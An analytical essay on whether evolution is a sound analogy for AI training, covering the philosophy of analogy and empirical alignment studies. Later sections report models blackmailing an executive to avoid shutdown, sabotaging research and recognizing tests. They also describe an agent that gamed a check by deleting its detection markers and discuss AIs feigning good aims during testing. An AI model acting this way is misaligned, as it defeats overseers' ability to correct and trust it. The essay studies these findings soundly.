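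A further reply to Grace raises a harder problem. Suppose that people in the future replace their DNA with another material that carries their traits. We could say that they have failed, because only genes made of DNA ever spread in the past, or that they have succeeded, because what spread was inherited machinery that happened to be made of DNA. Both descriptions fit the whole history of animal life, and the reader saw no fact that would make one of them correct. The earlier algebra showed that a learned rule can fit every training example and still leave new cases open. The measure of evolutionary success has the same problem, so we can't tell from biology whether children without DNA would count as a departure from it.

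### What counts as alignment

Soares wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) after people kept disputing the claim in its title. He asks readers to imagine that someone offers to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe places with plenty of food more efficiently. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept. They would also agree to die if something could use their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Soares expects most people to find that offer abhorrent.

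Specialists seem to agree with him about motives. A commenter on his post explained that biologists used to model animals as if they maximized fitness, but few believed that animals decide this way. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this model with the idea that brains contain many separate adaptations for things like food, mates and kin. Even Cannell thinks that a brain pursues a complicated stand-in for fitness that varies from person to person.

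The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about what to call them:

| Meaning of "aligned" | Are humans aligned with fitness? |
|---|---|
| Knowingly pursuing the measure | Hardly anyone is, and our distant ancestors couldn't have been |
| Scoring well on it so far | Yes, if we count copies; a relative measure gives no answer for a whole species |
| Scoring as high as possible | No, since many people could raise far more children than they do |

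The argument about AI doesn't depend on humans having fallen short of the most offspring possible, since nobody requires an AI to be as helpful as physically possible. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observed that humans do much better at producing babies than chance would, though much worse than they could. Humans' reproductive success so far doesn't refute the argument either, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it became powerful.

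Cannell's own reasoning also makes his count less reassuring. He attributes humanity's success partly to its large population, in which the odd aims of individuals tend to cancel out. He estimates only a 50 to 90 percent chance that the result would still have scored reasonably well on fitness if one medieval person had taken over the world by magic. He thinks a sudden takeover by a single AI is unlikely, but he accepts that it would make disaster more likely.

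The AI argument depends on a fact about aims, because a mind's aims affect what it does with new powers. On this point, the human case meets Bartha's first condition. Selection kept whatever drives led to enough surviving offspring, and those drives did not include a wish to maximize fitness. This supports the modest claim that selecting for something can produce a mind that doesn't pursue it.

A mind that doesn't care about the measure it was selected on may still do well by it. A mother who has never heard of genes may look after her children very well, and an AI that cared about people could treat them well without caring about its training score. Soares similarly distinguishes the claim that humans don't maximize fitness from the more controversial claim that the future would go badly if AIs valued goodness only as we value fitness. To get from the first claim to the second, we also need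 reason to think that the score will collapse as the mind becomes more powerful.

The evidence from human history is mixed on that point. The human population grew enormously as people's powers increased, and births per woman have fallen to about the replacement rate only recently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people's desires and their genetic fitness to diverge much further, but their most extreme example, a child without DNA, is hypothetical.

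## Is training an AI enough like evolution?

Even if natural selection did fail to give people the aim it selected for, the argument about AI still has to pass Bartha's second condition. There must be some reason to think that training could fail in the same way, and no known difference between the two processes in a feature that the original failure depended on. Natural selection and gradient descent differ in dozens of ways, but most of the differences don't weaken the argument. For example, natural selection worked on carbon-based organisms, but nobody thinks that is why people use condoms.

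Which differences between evolution and AI training matter depends on how we explain the failure. A short explanation is that selection acted only on our ancestors' behavior, and the motives behind that behavior stopped serving fitness when conditions changed. A longer explanation adds that genes could shape motives only crudely, that nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, and that nobody was checking the results. Everything in the short explanation also applies to AI training, but the three conditions added by the longer one apply only partly, if at all.

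| Feature | Natural selection of humans | Training of an AI | Did the failure depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process keeps | whatever reproduces well | whatever scores well | Yes |
| How motives affect the outcome | only through behavior | only through behavior | Yes |
| Later conditions | differ from the earlier ones | differ from the training examples | Yes |
| What the process adjusts | a genome, which sets up a brain that then learns | the network itself | Disputed |
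| Concept of the target | our ancestors had none | the network learns a good deal about what people want | Disputed |
| Choice of surroundings and rewards | nobody chose them | developers choose them | Disputed |
| Correction of mistakes | nobody looked for any | developers test and retrain | Yes, for any mistake that testing would have revealed |

Many of these entries are disputed because human evolution happened only once. All of these features were present together, so we can't tell from history which of them were necessary for the failure. A doctor has the same problem when a patient takes four new medicines on the same day and develops a rash.

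### What selection by results explains

Defenders of the comparison usually rely on the short explanation. They can grant every difference in the table and reply that the moral requires only a process that keeps whatever scores well. The earlier example of a program that should return the number we give it shows how far this reply goes. We trained the program on 0 and 1, and the rule g(x) = x + c · x(x − 1) fitted both examples for any value of c. Now let c be a weight for gradient descent to adjust. The training error is

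(g(0) − 0)² + (g(1) − 1)² = 0, whatever c is

The slope of the error with respect to c is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. Blind trial and error would do no better, since no value of c scores better than any other.

Gradient descent is much more efficient than blind search at reducing an error. In a network with a million weights, suppose we take a small step in a random direction, or in the opposite direction if that works better. On average, this reduces the error by only about 1/1,250 as much as an equally long step straight down the slope. But when two rules score equally well, which one the network learns depends on things like the starting values of its weights and its structure, not on the efficiency of the search. In the example, the program always follows the intended rule if it starts with c = 0 and never does if it starts with c = 1.

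Genomes and networks differ greatly in these other influences, so we can't use the short explanation to estimate how often a trained network will end up with the wrong aim.

Processes that select by results can even disagree about which behavior to produce. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of copies of one AI agent. In each generation, the environment rewards either finishing a task or following a rule of conduct. The same choice is right for every copy, and only copies that made it reproduce. Suppose that finishing the task is right in 80 percent of generations. A single copy does best by always finishing the task, because it then succeeds 80 percent of the time. If it divided its choices in the ratio 80 to 20, it would succeed only

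0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time

A population in which every copy always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. The population that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80 percent of copies pursue the task and 20 percent pursue conduct.

The three researchers then trained small neural networks in a similar environment. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved toward always taking the more frequently rewarded one, although selection among copies would eventually wipe out a population that behaved this way. Given the same information, networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward came close to the mixture that selection favors, provided they kept practicing on their whole history. Brennan and colleagues warn that nobody has yet established a connection to real AI systems.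 Still, their result suggests that we need to know more about a process than that it selects by results.

### What evolution adjusted

A genome helps to build a brain, which then learns opinions and skills over decades. Most of what the brain has learned disappears when the person dies. Gradient descent, in contrast, adjusts the network that the company will release. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. Selection had to work through fairly crude drives and leave the rest to learning.

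Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, bases two arguments on this difference, one about the sudden growth of abilities and the other about aims. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point when an AI's abilities outrun its good behavior.

On abilities, Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second for the 20 years of a generation:

2 × 20 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

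An animal's brain takes a billion steps of learning in the time evolution makes one adjustment to the genome. Most animals lose all of that learning when they die. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge accumulated more than 100,000 times faster than evolution could improve the genome. Pope thinks this is why human abilities grew so suddenly with so little change in the brain. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so AI has no comparable loss to recover.

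This is a good example of how to apply Bartha's condition. Pope identifies what produced the sudden growth in the source and shows that AI training lacks it. A model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also illustrates how much it matters whether learning is passed on. In the model, the environment changes, and at first only one individual in 10,000 is suited to the new conditions. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the resulting loss of growth. If individuals pass on what they learn, it takes about 22. The speedup depends on the model's inputs, and here it is far below 100,000-fold.

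A defender can reply that culture involves more than passing knowledge on. People also judge which ideas make sense, build on those and discard the rest, and they can keep doing this indefinitely without a teacher. An AI that could do the same might change its own circumstances as drastically as humans have changed theirs. AI systems can now do some of this. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. OpenAI says the agents shared partial results, built on the promising ones, and then spent 17 hours verifying the solution by computer.

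Pope had written that AI could advance very quickly if AI systems began to do AI research, though he expected the change to be less abrupt than it was for humans and easier to study beforehand. Such rapid progress would not support the comparison with evolution, because it would have a different cause.

On aims, Pope argues that people alive today have been learning in the modern world since birth, and were never trained on the savannah and then released into it. Ancient and modern people are like two networks that started out alike and learned from different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. They are not an example of a single trained system changing its behavior in new conditions.

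Pope's objection is right about ice cream, since nobody is born with a finished taste for it. But when sweet food was scarce, selection favored a tongue and brain that respond to sugar, and we still respond that way in supermarkets, where sweet food is plentiful. The objection shows that we should look for the mismatch in our inborn rewards rather than in the adult mind, but the mismatch still exists.

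In AI, the closest counterpart to inborn rewards may be the rewards that developers program. This suggests repairing the comparison by imagining, in place of evolution, an intelligent designer who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have many descendants. She gave them hunger, pain, curiosity and sexual desire, tested her design in Africa, and left. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress their hunger, preventing the pregnancies that sexual desire was supposed to cause, and satisfying their curiosity by exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen.

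We can't say whether the designer would be disappointed, because we made her up and can give her any purpose. But she would surely be surprised, even though she designed every drive. This version avoids Pope's objection, since AI developers also choose rewards and then let a system learn. However, it is no longer an argument from natural selection, and it predicts surprises, which need not be disasters. It also relies on the designer staying away for 100,000 years.

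Pope offers his own parable, in which a company called EVO-Inc. makes cars that sometimes explode. People who want to build safe cars investigate and find that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from these explosions. The principle is sound, but the story works because Pope picked a cause that no sensible company would share. If the cause had been a badly designed fuel tank, EVO-Inc.'s competitors should have paid close attention. The parable can't settle the dispute about evolution, which is over whether evolution's failure had a cause more like the landmines or more like the fuel tank.

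### A concept nobody had

Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could not make them want to spread their genes. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous amount of human writing what people like, fear and object to, usually before its developers start rewarding it for being helpful. Training can then use a concept the model already has. If evolution failed because our ancestors lacked the relevant concept, the argument from evolution to AI fails.

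Soares usually answers that biologists understand genetic fitness and still don't live by it. But the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the idea of inclusive fitness only in 1964, about two generations ago, so selection has had no time to favor people who understood it and acted on it. Nobody has yet seen what long selection does to minds that know what it favors. AI training rewards systems for acting on concepts they already have, and the human case is no guide to the result.

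A better answer is that an AI with a good understanding of people may score well because it cares about what its developers want, or because it cares about something else and understands that it can pass by showing them what they want to see. If the behavior is the same, developers can't tell from the score which motive produced it. The understanding that makes good motives easier to produce also makes pretense possible. This is a serious argument, but apes never pretended to care about their genes in order to be selected, so it doesn't come from evolution either.

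### Choosing the data and checking the result

Developers can also do something about a failure once they find it. In the example of the program that returns numbers, suppose that c starts at 1 and they test the program on 2. It returns 4. They add 2 to the training examples, which makes the error (2c)² = 4c² and its slope 8c. With a step size of 0.1, each update gives

new c = c − 0.1 × 8c = 0.2c

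Three updates reduce c from 1 to 0.008, which makes the program's answer for 2 almost exactly right. Evolution had no counterpart to this correction. When people began to use contraception, nobody compared the result with a plan and adjusted the genome.

This difference weakens the argument more than any other in the table. The human failure grew so large because nobody was there to notice it. The defender replies that correction works only on faults that a test reveals. Adding an example at 2 still leaves rules that go wrong at 3, and an AI may have a reason to behave well during tests.

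Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that half of all candidate AIs have bad aims. The developers' tests pass every good one, and they also pass a fraction q of the bad ones. Among the AIs that pass, the share with bad aims is

q / (1 + q)

If q is 0.1, testing reduces the share from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If bad AIs can recognize a test and behave well throughout it, q is 1, and the share stays at 50 percent however often the developers repeat the test. The study of evolution can't provide a value for q, because natural selection involved no inspectors whom organisms could deceive.

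A test can also measure the wrong thing, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent's behavior is a single number, and learning moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the evaluator rewards. To see the effect, leave out the model's other steps and suppose that behavior starts at 0.40, the ideal is 0.60, and the evaluator mistakenly rewards 0.70. If each round covers a tenth of the remaining distance, then

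behavior after t rounds = 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.9ᵗ

The agent reaches the ideal between the tenth and eleventh rounds, passes it and settles near 0.70. If it covers a fifth of the distance in each round, it passes the ideal after about five rounds. The evaluator sees steady progress throughout. Lo and Zhao prove that an agent that tries out more variants of itself reaches the mistaken target sooner but ends up no closer to the ideal.

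A real example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One version got a perfect score on a test for whether agents report using software they never ran. It did this by removing the markers that the test used to detect such false reports.

In the same model, natural selection eventually corrects the problem, because it depends on real results and not on the evaluator's opinion. A group that already behaves ideally slowly outgrows the others. This oddly reverses the usual moral, since blind selection is more reliable here than a search guided by a bad evaluator. But it works only if some of the population behaved ideally from the start and there is enough time to wait.

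### Blind selection and guided selection

If it matters that people choose what to reward, animal breeding should be a better source for the analogy than natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in. They can also produce traits that would be fatal in the wild, such as the tiny size of teacup dogs. Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would replace its analogy to evolution with one to breeding, and they find the example of dogs fairly reassuring.

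*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines the distinction in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks's argument is about selection among finished systems, which companies copy, sell or abandon, not about gradient descent inside one of them. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, some types leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three.

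Spaniels also meet Lewontin's conditions, as Boudry and Friederich point out. The conditions hold whether selection is blind or directed by a breeder, but the results can be very different. People made many breeds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks's premises are true of selection in the broad sense, but his conclusion follows only if selection is blind.

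Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because people at OpenAI decided what its successor would be. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe." People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for deadliness. An AI that began copying itself without permission would have "gone feral," and they agree with Hendrycks that blind competition among powerful feral AIs would be extremely dangerous.

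Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a clever AI might discover what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. They answer that the AI would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide anything, so such deception can't explain how selection makes AI selfish. This answer works against Hendrycks, who has to explain where the selfishness comes from, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that training produces strange aims by accident and that an AI with almost any aim has a reason to protect it. Boudry and Friederich recognize this argument, a version of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, but place it outside the scope of their paper.

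They quote a remark of Darwin's that partly supports the pessimists. A breeder, he wrote, "can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature can act on "the whole machinery of life." Guided selection lets people control the traits they can see, but the rest may change in ways they didn't intend. That is how breeders who looked only at the number of eggs got the aggressive hens that kept their neighbors from laying. AI developers have the same problem to the extent that they judge a system by its outward behavior, although they can examine its insides far more closely than Darwin's breeders could examine a pigeon's brain.

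*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how long selection would continue to favor AIs that help people. In the model, helping people slows the growth of a family of AI systems in normal times. But systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them, so helpfulness works like insurance. Selection favors no helpfulness at all if people can't tell well enough which systems were helpful, or if the systems can too easily restore themselves. Harsh penalties don't necessarily solve this problem, because they can increase the advantage of merely looking helpful or of escaping control.

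This makes the idea of going feral somewhat more precise by suggesting that an AI could become dangerous gradually as it came to need people less. But Lo and Zhao study which AI systems multiply, whereas the evolution parable is about what training puts into each one. Their papers, and the related one with Brennan, also represent an AI by how often it takes a certain action. The models don't represent any aim behind the action, so they can't show whether a system that behaves well wants what its developers want.

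### A lifetime of learning, and an upbringing

Pope would rather compare AI training with how a brain learns during one lifetime. Both make many small changes to the connections in a single network and keep the results. He isn't very enthusiastic about this comparison either, and calls "being more informative than evolution" a "stupidly low bar."

Human learning suggests that rewards shape what a learner wants without becoming the thing it wants. Most people know that cocaine produces intense pleasure but don't want to take it. The rewards of friendship teach people to care about their friends, and few would trade them for a pill that produced the same feelings. If AI systems resemble us in this, they will become attached to things that went along with reward during training, which could be good or bad depending on what those things are. But whole societies seem to drift toward more direct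 ways of satisfying inborn drives, such as junk food, video games and opioids, even though many individuals resist.

The billions of people in this source all have nearly the same inborn drives. For predicting what a learner with quite different drives would want, they are therefore closer to one case, which is all evolution offers, than to eight billion. Developers also have an advantage over parents because they can decide which behavior to reward, while a child's brain may make bullying enjoyable whatever the parents think of it.

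Upbringing is a part of lifetime learning that involves adults who want the child to turn out a particular way. Barnett and colleagues relied on this analogy when they pointed out that people raised to condemn lending at interest usually do condemn it. The analogy suggests that a learner will absorb most of the values around it, with exceptions and some rebellion. But it leaves out that children are born ready to care about approval and to imitate the people who look after them, whereas a chimpanzee raised in the same house doesn't grow up to share its owners' values.

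Developers can also retrain a network whenever they like, which parents can't do to a grown child. Brennan and colleagues tested how retraining affects good behavior in their small networks. They first "socialized" the networks, using human rewards to teach them when a task should give way to a rule, then moved them to an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. A network that had learned to predict rewards, and kept practicing on its whole history, broke some rules that people had never rewarded it for breaking. It did so about 12 percent of the time after 21 exposures to each situation, while similar networks that trained only on the newest example did so more than 97 percent of the time after three or four exposures. If large AI systems behave like this, their good behavior will last only if developers design later training to preserve it.

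### Choosing among the sources

| Source | What it suggests about a trained AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | It will have aims of its own that happened to go with a good score | Developers, their tests, and the AI's understanding of what they want |
| Selective breeding | It will mostly show the behavior that people selected, with some unwanted side effects | Direct adjustment of the network, and the instincts that animals already had |
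| Learning in one lifetime | It will care about various things that went with reward | The developers' choice of rewards |
| Upbringing | It will take on most of the values it was taught | The inborn social drives that make teaching work |

Part of choosing among these sources requires no prior view about AI. People who disagree completely about the danger can agree that training adjusts the network directly, that its results last, and that developers choose the rewards. If we only counted how many of these features each source shares with training, natural selection would rank last.

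But counting is a bad method here, as it was for Reid's planets. We need to know which features determine a trained system's aims, which is one of the main things people disagree about. Someone who thinks that aims closely follow rewarded behavior will find breeding the best comparison, because breeders control what they reward. Someone who thinks that almost any aim can lie behind good behavior will answer that a breeder's control over behavior is irrelevant. Each chooses a source based on the belief about AI that the source was supposed to support.

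Using several sources at once doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural selection suggests a 90 percent chance of a badly wrong aim and breeding suggests 20 percent. If we give natural selection a weight of w, and breeding the rest, then

chance of a badly wrong aim = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

This comes to 76 percent if the weight w is 0.8 and 34 percent if w is 0.2. We can't determine from biology what w should be.

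Nobody has to choose among the four sources, though, to accept the modest claim, because all four show that rewarding something can produce a creature that wants something else. People use condoms, hens attack their neighbors, people who study the brain's reward system turn down cocaine, and the children of strict parents sometimes rebel. Finding this in four such different processes is more convincing than finding it in evolution alone.

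All four sources also lack a case like the one that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI more capable than everyone who supervises it. No dog has ever outwitted all the dog breeders together. Children often become stronger and cleverer than their parents, but they still live among other adults who are their equals. Natural selection had no plans that humans could discover and frustrate.

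## How much belief can a good analogy earn when AI can be observed directly?

The choice among apes, dogs and children as analogies for AI matters less now that people can study AI itself. Developers and outside researchers test capable systems, change the training and test again. Whether this makes the analogies obsolete depends on whether people use them to justify investigating a claim about AI or to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

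### Worth investigating, or likely?

A claim can deserve investigation without being probable. A doctor who orders a biopsy considers cancer plausible but may still think it unlikely. Nor is a much higher probability enough to make a claim worth investigating. The chance that a stranger has an even number of hairs is about 50 percent, but nobody has a reason to count them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that translating between the two ideas is hard, and gives an example from Charles Darwin. In an 1860 letter, Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew about variation and the struggle to survive, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree." He treated this as permission to test whether the idea explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did.

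An argument that passes Bartha's two conditions gives the same kind of permission. A writer who wants to conclude "almost certainly" from the evolution analogy also needs a way to turn an analogy into a probability, and the usual theory of evidence makes that difficult.

### Why an analogy is seldom new evidence

On the Bayesian theory, people hold beliefs with some probability and revise them as they learn. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if

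P(H given E and K) > P(H given K)

where K is everything the person knew already. Most people who hear the evolution parable already know that humans evolved and use contraception. E is then part of K, the two sides are equal, and the parable has provided no support. It may point out a connection they had missed, but it hasn't told them a new fact. (Someone who hears about the aggressive hens for the first time does learn one.) A further problem is that a new hypothesis may not have an earlier probability for the analogy to raise.

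The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to all rules that raise a probability without new evidence, which would include a rule that a good analogy adds ten percentage points. Suppose you think a claim is 50 percent likely, and you know that an analogy will move you to 60 percent tomorrow although you will learn no new facts. Today you would accept $50 in exchange for a promise to pay $100 if the claim is true. Tomorrow you would pay $60 to cancel that promise. Anyone who knew your rule could plan these trades and gain $10 from you whether or not the claim is true.

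One solution is to use analogies to set a hypothesis's starting probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought they could show that a new hypothesis is serious, meaning that its starting probability should be high enough for later evidence to make it the leading hypothesis. Bartha takes a similar view. This is a legitimate use of analogies, but "high enough" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent, and the approach applies only to hypotheses that people haven't yet considered.

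Another option is to let people revise their probabilities without any rule. Archaeologists often change their minds when somebody points out a new way to interpret old finds, and it would be odd to call them all irrational. Without a rule, nobody can plan bets against them in advance. But we also can't criticize a bad revision. If two people hear the sparrow story, and one goes from 5 to 50 percent while the other doesn't move, we have no basis for saying which of them made a mistake.

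A more ambitious proposal is to collect new evidence by experimenting on a stand-in for a system that people can't reach. Philosophers have developed this idea in most detail for black holes.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off faint radiation. It is too weak for astronomers to detect against the microwave glow that fills the universe. In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in a fluid. If water drains from a bath faster than sound can travel back up through it, sound can't escape from beyond a certain point, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call this a dumb (mute) hole. With a suitable flow, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those for a field around a black hole, so a dumb hole should give off faint sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting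 the effect in an ultracold gas.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such an experiment could confirm Hawking's prediction about real black holes. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) quotes their claim that it would give "much stronger support" than an ordinary analogy. The laboratory result is at least new, so it avoids the problem of facts that everybody already knows.

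Matching equations alone are not enough to make a fluid experiment evidence about black holes. Hawking's calculation involves waves so short that the physics he used should no longer apply to them, and the fluid calculation has the same problem with waves shorter than the gaps between molecules. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argued in 2005 that, under certain conditions, what happens at these tiny scales hardly affects the radiation in either system. If a fluid gives off the predicted sound, their claim becomes more likely, and so does the prediction about black holes.

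Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Let M be the claim that the standard model of black holes, which predicts the radiation, is accurate. Suppose that X is neither certain nor impossible, and that both M and the laboratory result are more likely if X is true. Then seeing the result raises the probability of M. Experiments on more kinds of fluid raise it further, but only up to a limit, since the most they can do is make us certain of X:

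largest possible gain in P(M) = (1 − P(X)) × [P(M given X) − P(M given not X)]

In their worked example, when X starts above 50 percent, three or four successful experiments provide nearly all of this gain. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, had suggested that such support might become conclusive, but the later analysis implies that it won't with reasonable starting probabilities. Dardashti and colleagues also prove that, if X starts above 50 percent, an experiment on a poorly understood fluid gives us more evidence about black holes than one on a well-understood fluid, because an expected success adds little evidence.

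Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the argument begs the question. The experiments can show that anything the model describes accurately will radiate. But physicists want to know whether the model describes black holes accurately, and no experiment on a fluid can establish that. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. Some philosophers think that any system organized in the right way is conscious, which could include the population of China taken as a whole. Observing thousands of conscious human beings won't persuade someone who doubts this, because none of those observations is about China as a whole.

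The theorem is correct, but it assumes that X is relevant to black holes, which is the point in dispute. A physicist who already accepts that link should become more confident after a successful experiment, but one who rejects it has no reason to. The link is much safer in another case that Dardashti and colleagues mention, because the researchers experimented on the same material they wanted to learn about. They wanted to know how well the iron in the earth's core conducts heat. They couldn't reach the core, so they heated iron samples with a laser and squeezed them between diamonds until they matched the conditions there.

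### Why similar analogies don't add up

Logic textbooks teach that several analogies support a conclusion better than one. The theorem about black holes shows how far this holds for the animal analogies in arguments about AI.

Let X now be the claim that selecting by results generally produces minds with other aims, whatever is being selected. Let M be the claim that an AI trained by current methods will have badly wrong aims. With invented numbers, suppose that X is 50 percent likely, and that M is 90 percent likely if X is true and 30 percent likely if it is false. Then

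P(M) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent

Someone who knows nothing about biology learns about humans and contraception and then about the hens. Suppose each case is four times as likely if X is true as if it is false. The odds on X go from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1, and the probability of M goes from 60 percent to 78 and then to 86. The second case adds less than half as much as the first, and more animals can never raise the probability of M above 90 percent. If the listener wrongly treated every animal as separate evidence about AI, by multiplying the odds on M by the same factor each time, ten animals would make M more than 99.9 percent likely.

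Crowther and colleagues' objection applies here too. The figures of 90 and 30 percent describe the link between animals and AI, so we can't test them with facts about hens. Someone who thinks gradient descent is too different from breeding for X to matter would put both figures at 30 percent, and the animal evidence then wouldn't change their estimate.

### A war already under way

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses a comparison with war to argue that people should stop consulting evolution altogether. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties. This is a sensible starting point for guessing the casualties in the next war, though we might adjust it for modern weapons or a particular conflict we see coming. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine must have caused fewer than a million casualties. Reports from that war, even if poor, are far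 better evidence about it than the average of other wars.

In the same way, the post argues, evolution may have been a reasonable part of somebody's best guess about AI in 2005. Researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in conditions that differ from their training, and even bad evidence of this kind is better than a comparison with apes. (A footnote admits that the war comparison is an analogy too.)

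A calculation shows why direct evidence should take over. Suppose that one person starts with an 80 percent probability that AI systems trained by current methods have badly wrong aims, because of evolution, and another starts with 20 percent, because of dogs. Both then see a series of independent test results, each of which is twice as likely if the systems' aims are good. Every result halves the odds of bad aims:

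odds after n results = starting odds / 2ⁿ

| Favorable results | Started at 80 percent | Started at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 3% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.02% |

These numbers are illustrative. The gap between the two people shrinks from 60 percentage points to less than half a point, so it hardly matters any more which animal they started with. Bad results would shrink the gap in the same way, with both people approaching 100 percent. But one person's odds are always 16 times the other's, which could still matter to someone deciding whether to accept a small risk of an enormous disaster.

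The calculation assumes that the results are more likely if the aims are good. If an AI with bad aims would pass the same tests, the results are as uninformative as the coworker's cookies, and the two people stay at 80 and 20 percent. Repeating one test a thousand times also provides less evidence than running a thousand independent tests. Direct evidence therefore replaces the analogies only to the extent that it distinguishes an AI with good aims from one that only behaves well.

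The war comparison also depends on which AI systems we are asking about. Today's systems are like a war already under way, so observing them is better than guessing how they behave. But people who fear a superintelligence are asking about future systems, which we can't observe yet.

### What researchers have seen

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the coin experiment described earlier. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. After they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped well, so its skills worked in the new levels although its apparent aim was wrong. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

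That experiment shows that a trained network *can* end up pursuing something other than what its makers rewarded, so the modest claim no longer depends on the analogy with evolution. It also shows that a small change in the training data can make a large difference, which we couldn't have learned from evolution.

Later experiments used far more capable systems. In one widely discussed test, a language model works as an agent with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models. The experiments mostly used two older models whose initial training predated the test's publication, so that training couldn't have included accounts of it.

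Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent.

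They then tried examples much less like the tests. In these, a human user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

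Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though few of these texts resembled the test. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came mostly from a gap in training. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. If they are right, the blackmail has a different cause from the one in the evolution parable, because the model was playing a familiar character rather than pursuing a strange aim acquired through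 reward. The general warning still applies, though, since good behavior in chats did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

Other results are less encouraging. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. According to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 had also become very good at recognizing tests, which is another reason to distrust its low blackmail rate. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and the fifth badly, so single-question tests can miss the problem.

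How far good behavior spreads seems to depend heavily on the details of training, since the examples of refusal carried over badly and the good advice carried over well. People could not have learned those details from apes, dogs or children.

Models also still misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of four cases in which advanced models from several developers did things like sabotage code and assist fraud. Someone who wants to know how current models behave should read studies like this one rather than reason from an analogy to evolution.

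### From present models to stronger ones

All of these systems were weak enough for people to study and retrain. As Manheim's reply to Barnett implied, using them to predict how an AI far more capable than its developers would behave is itself an argument by analogy.

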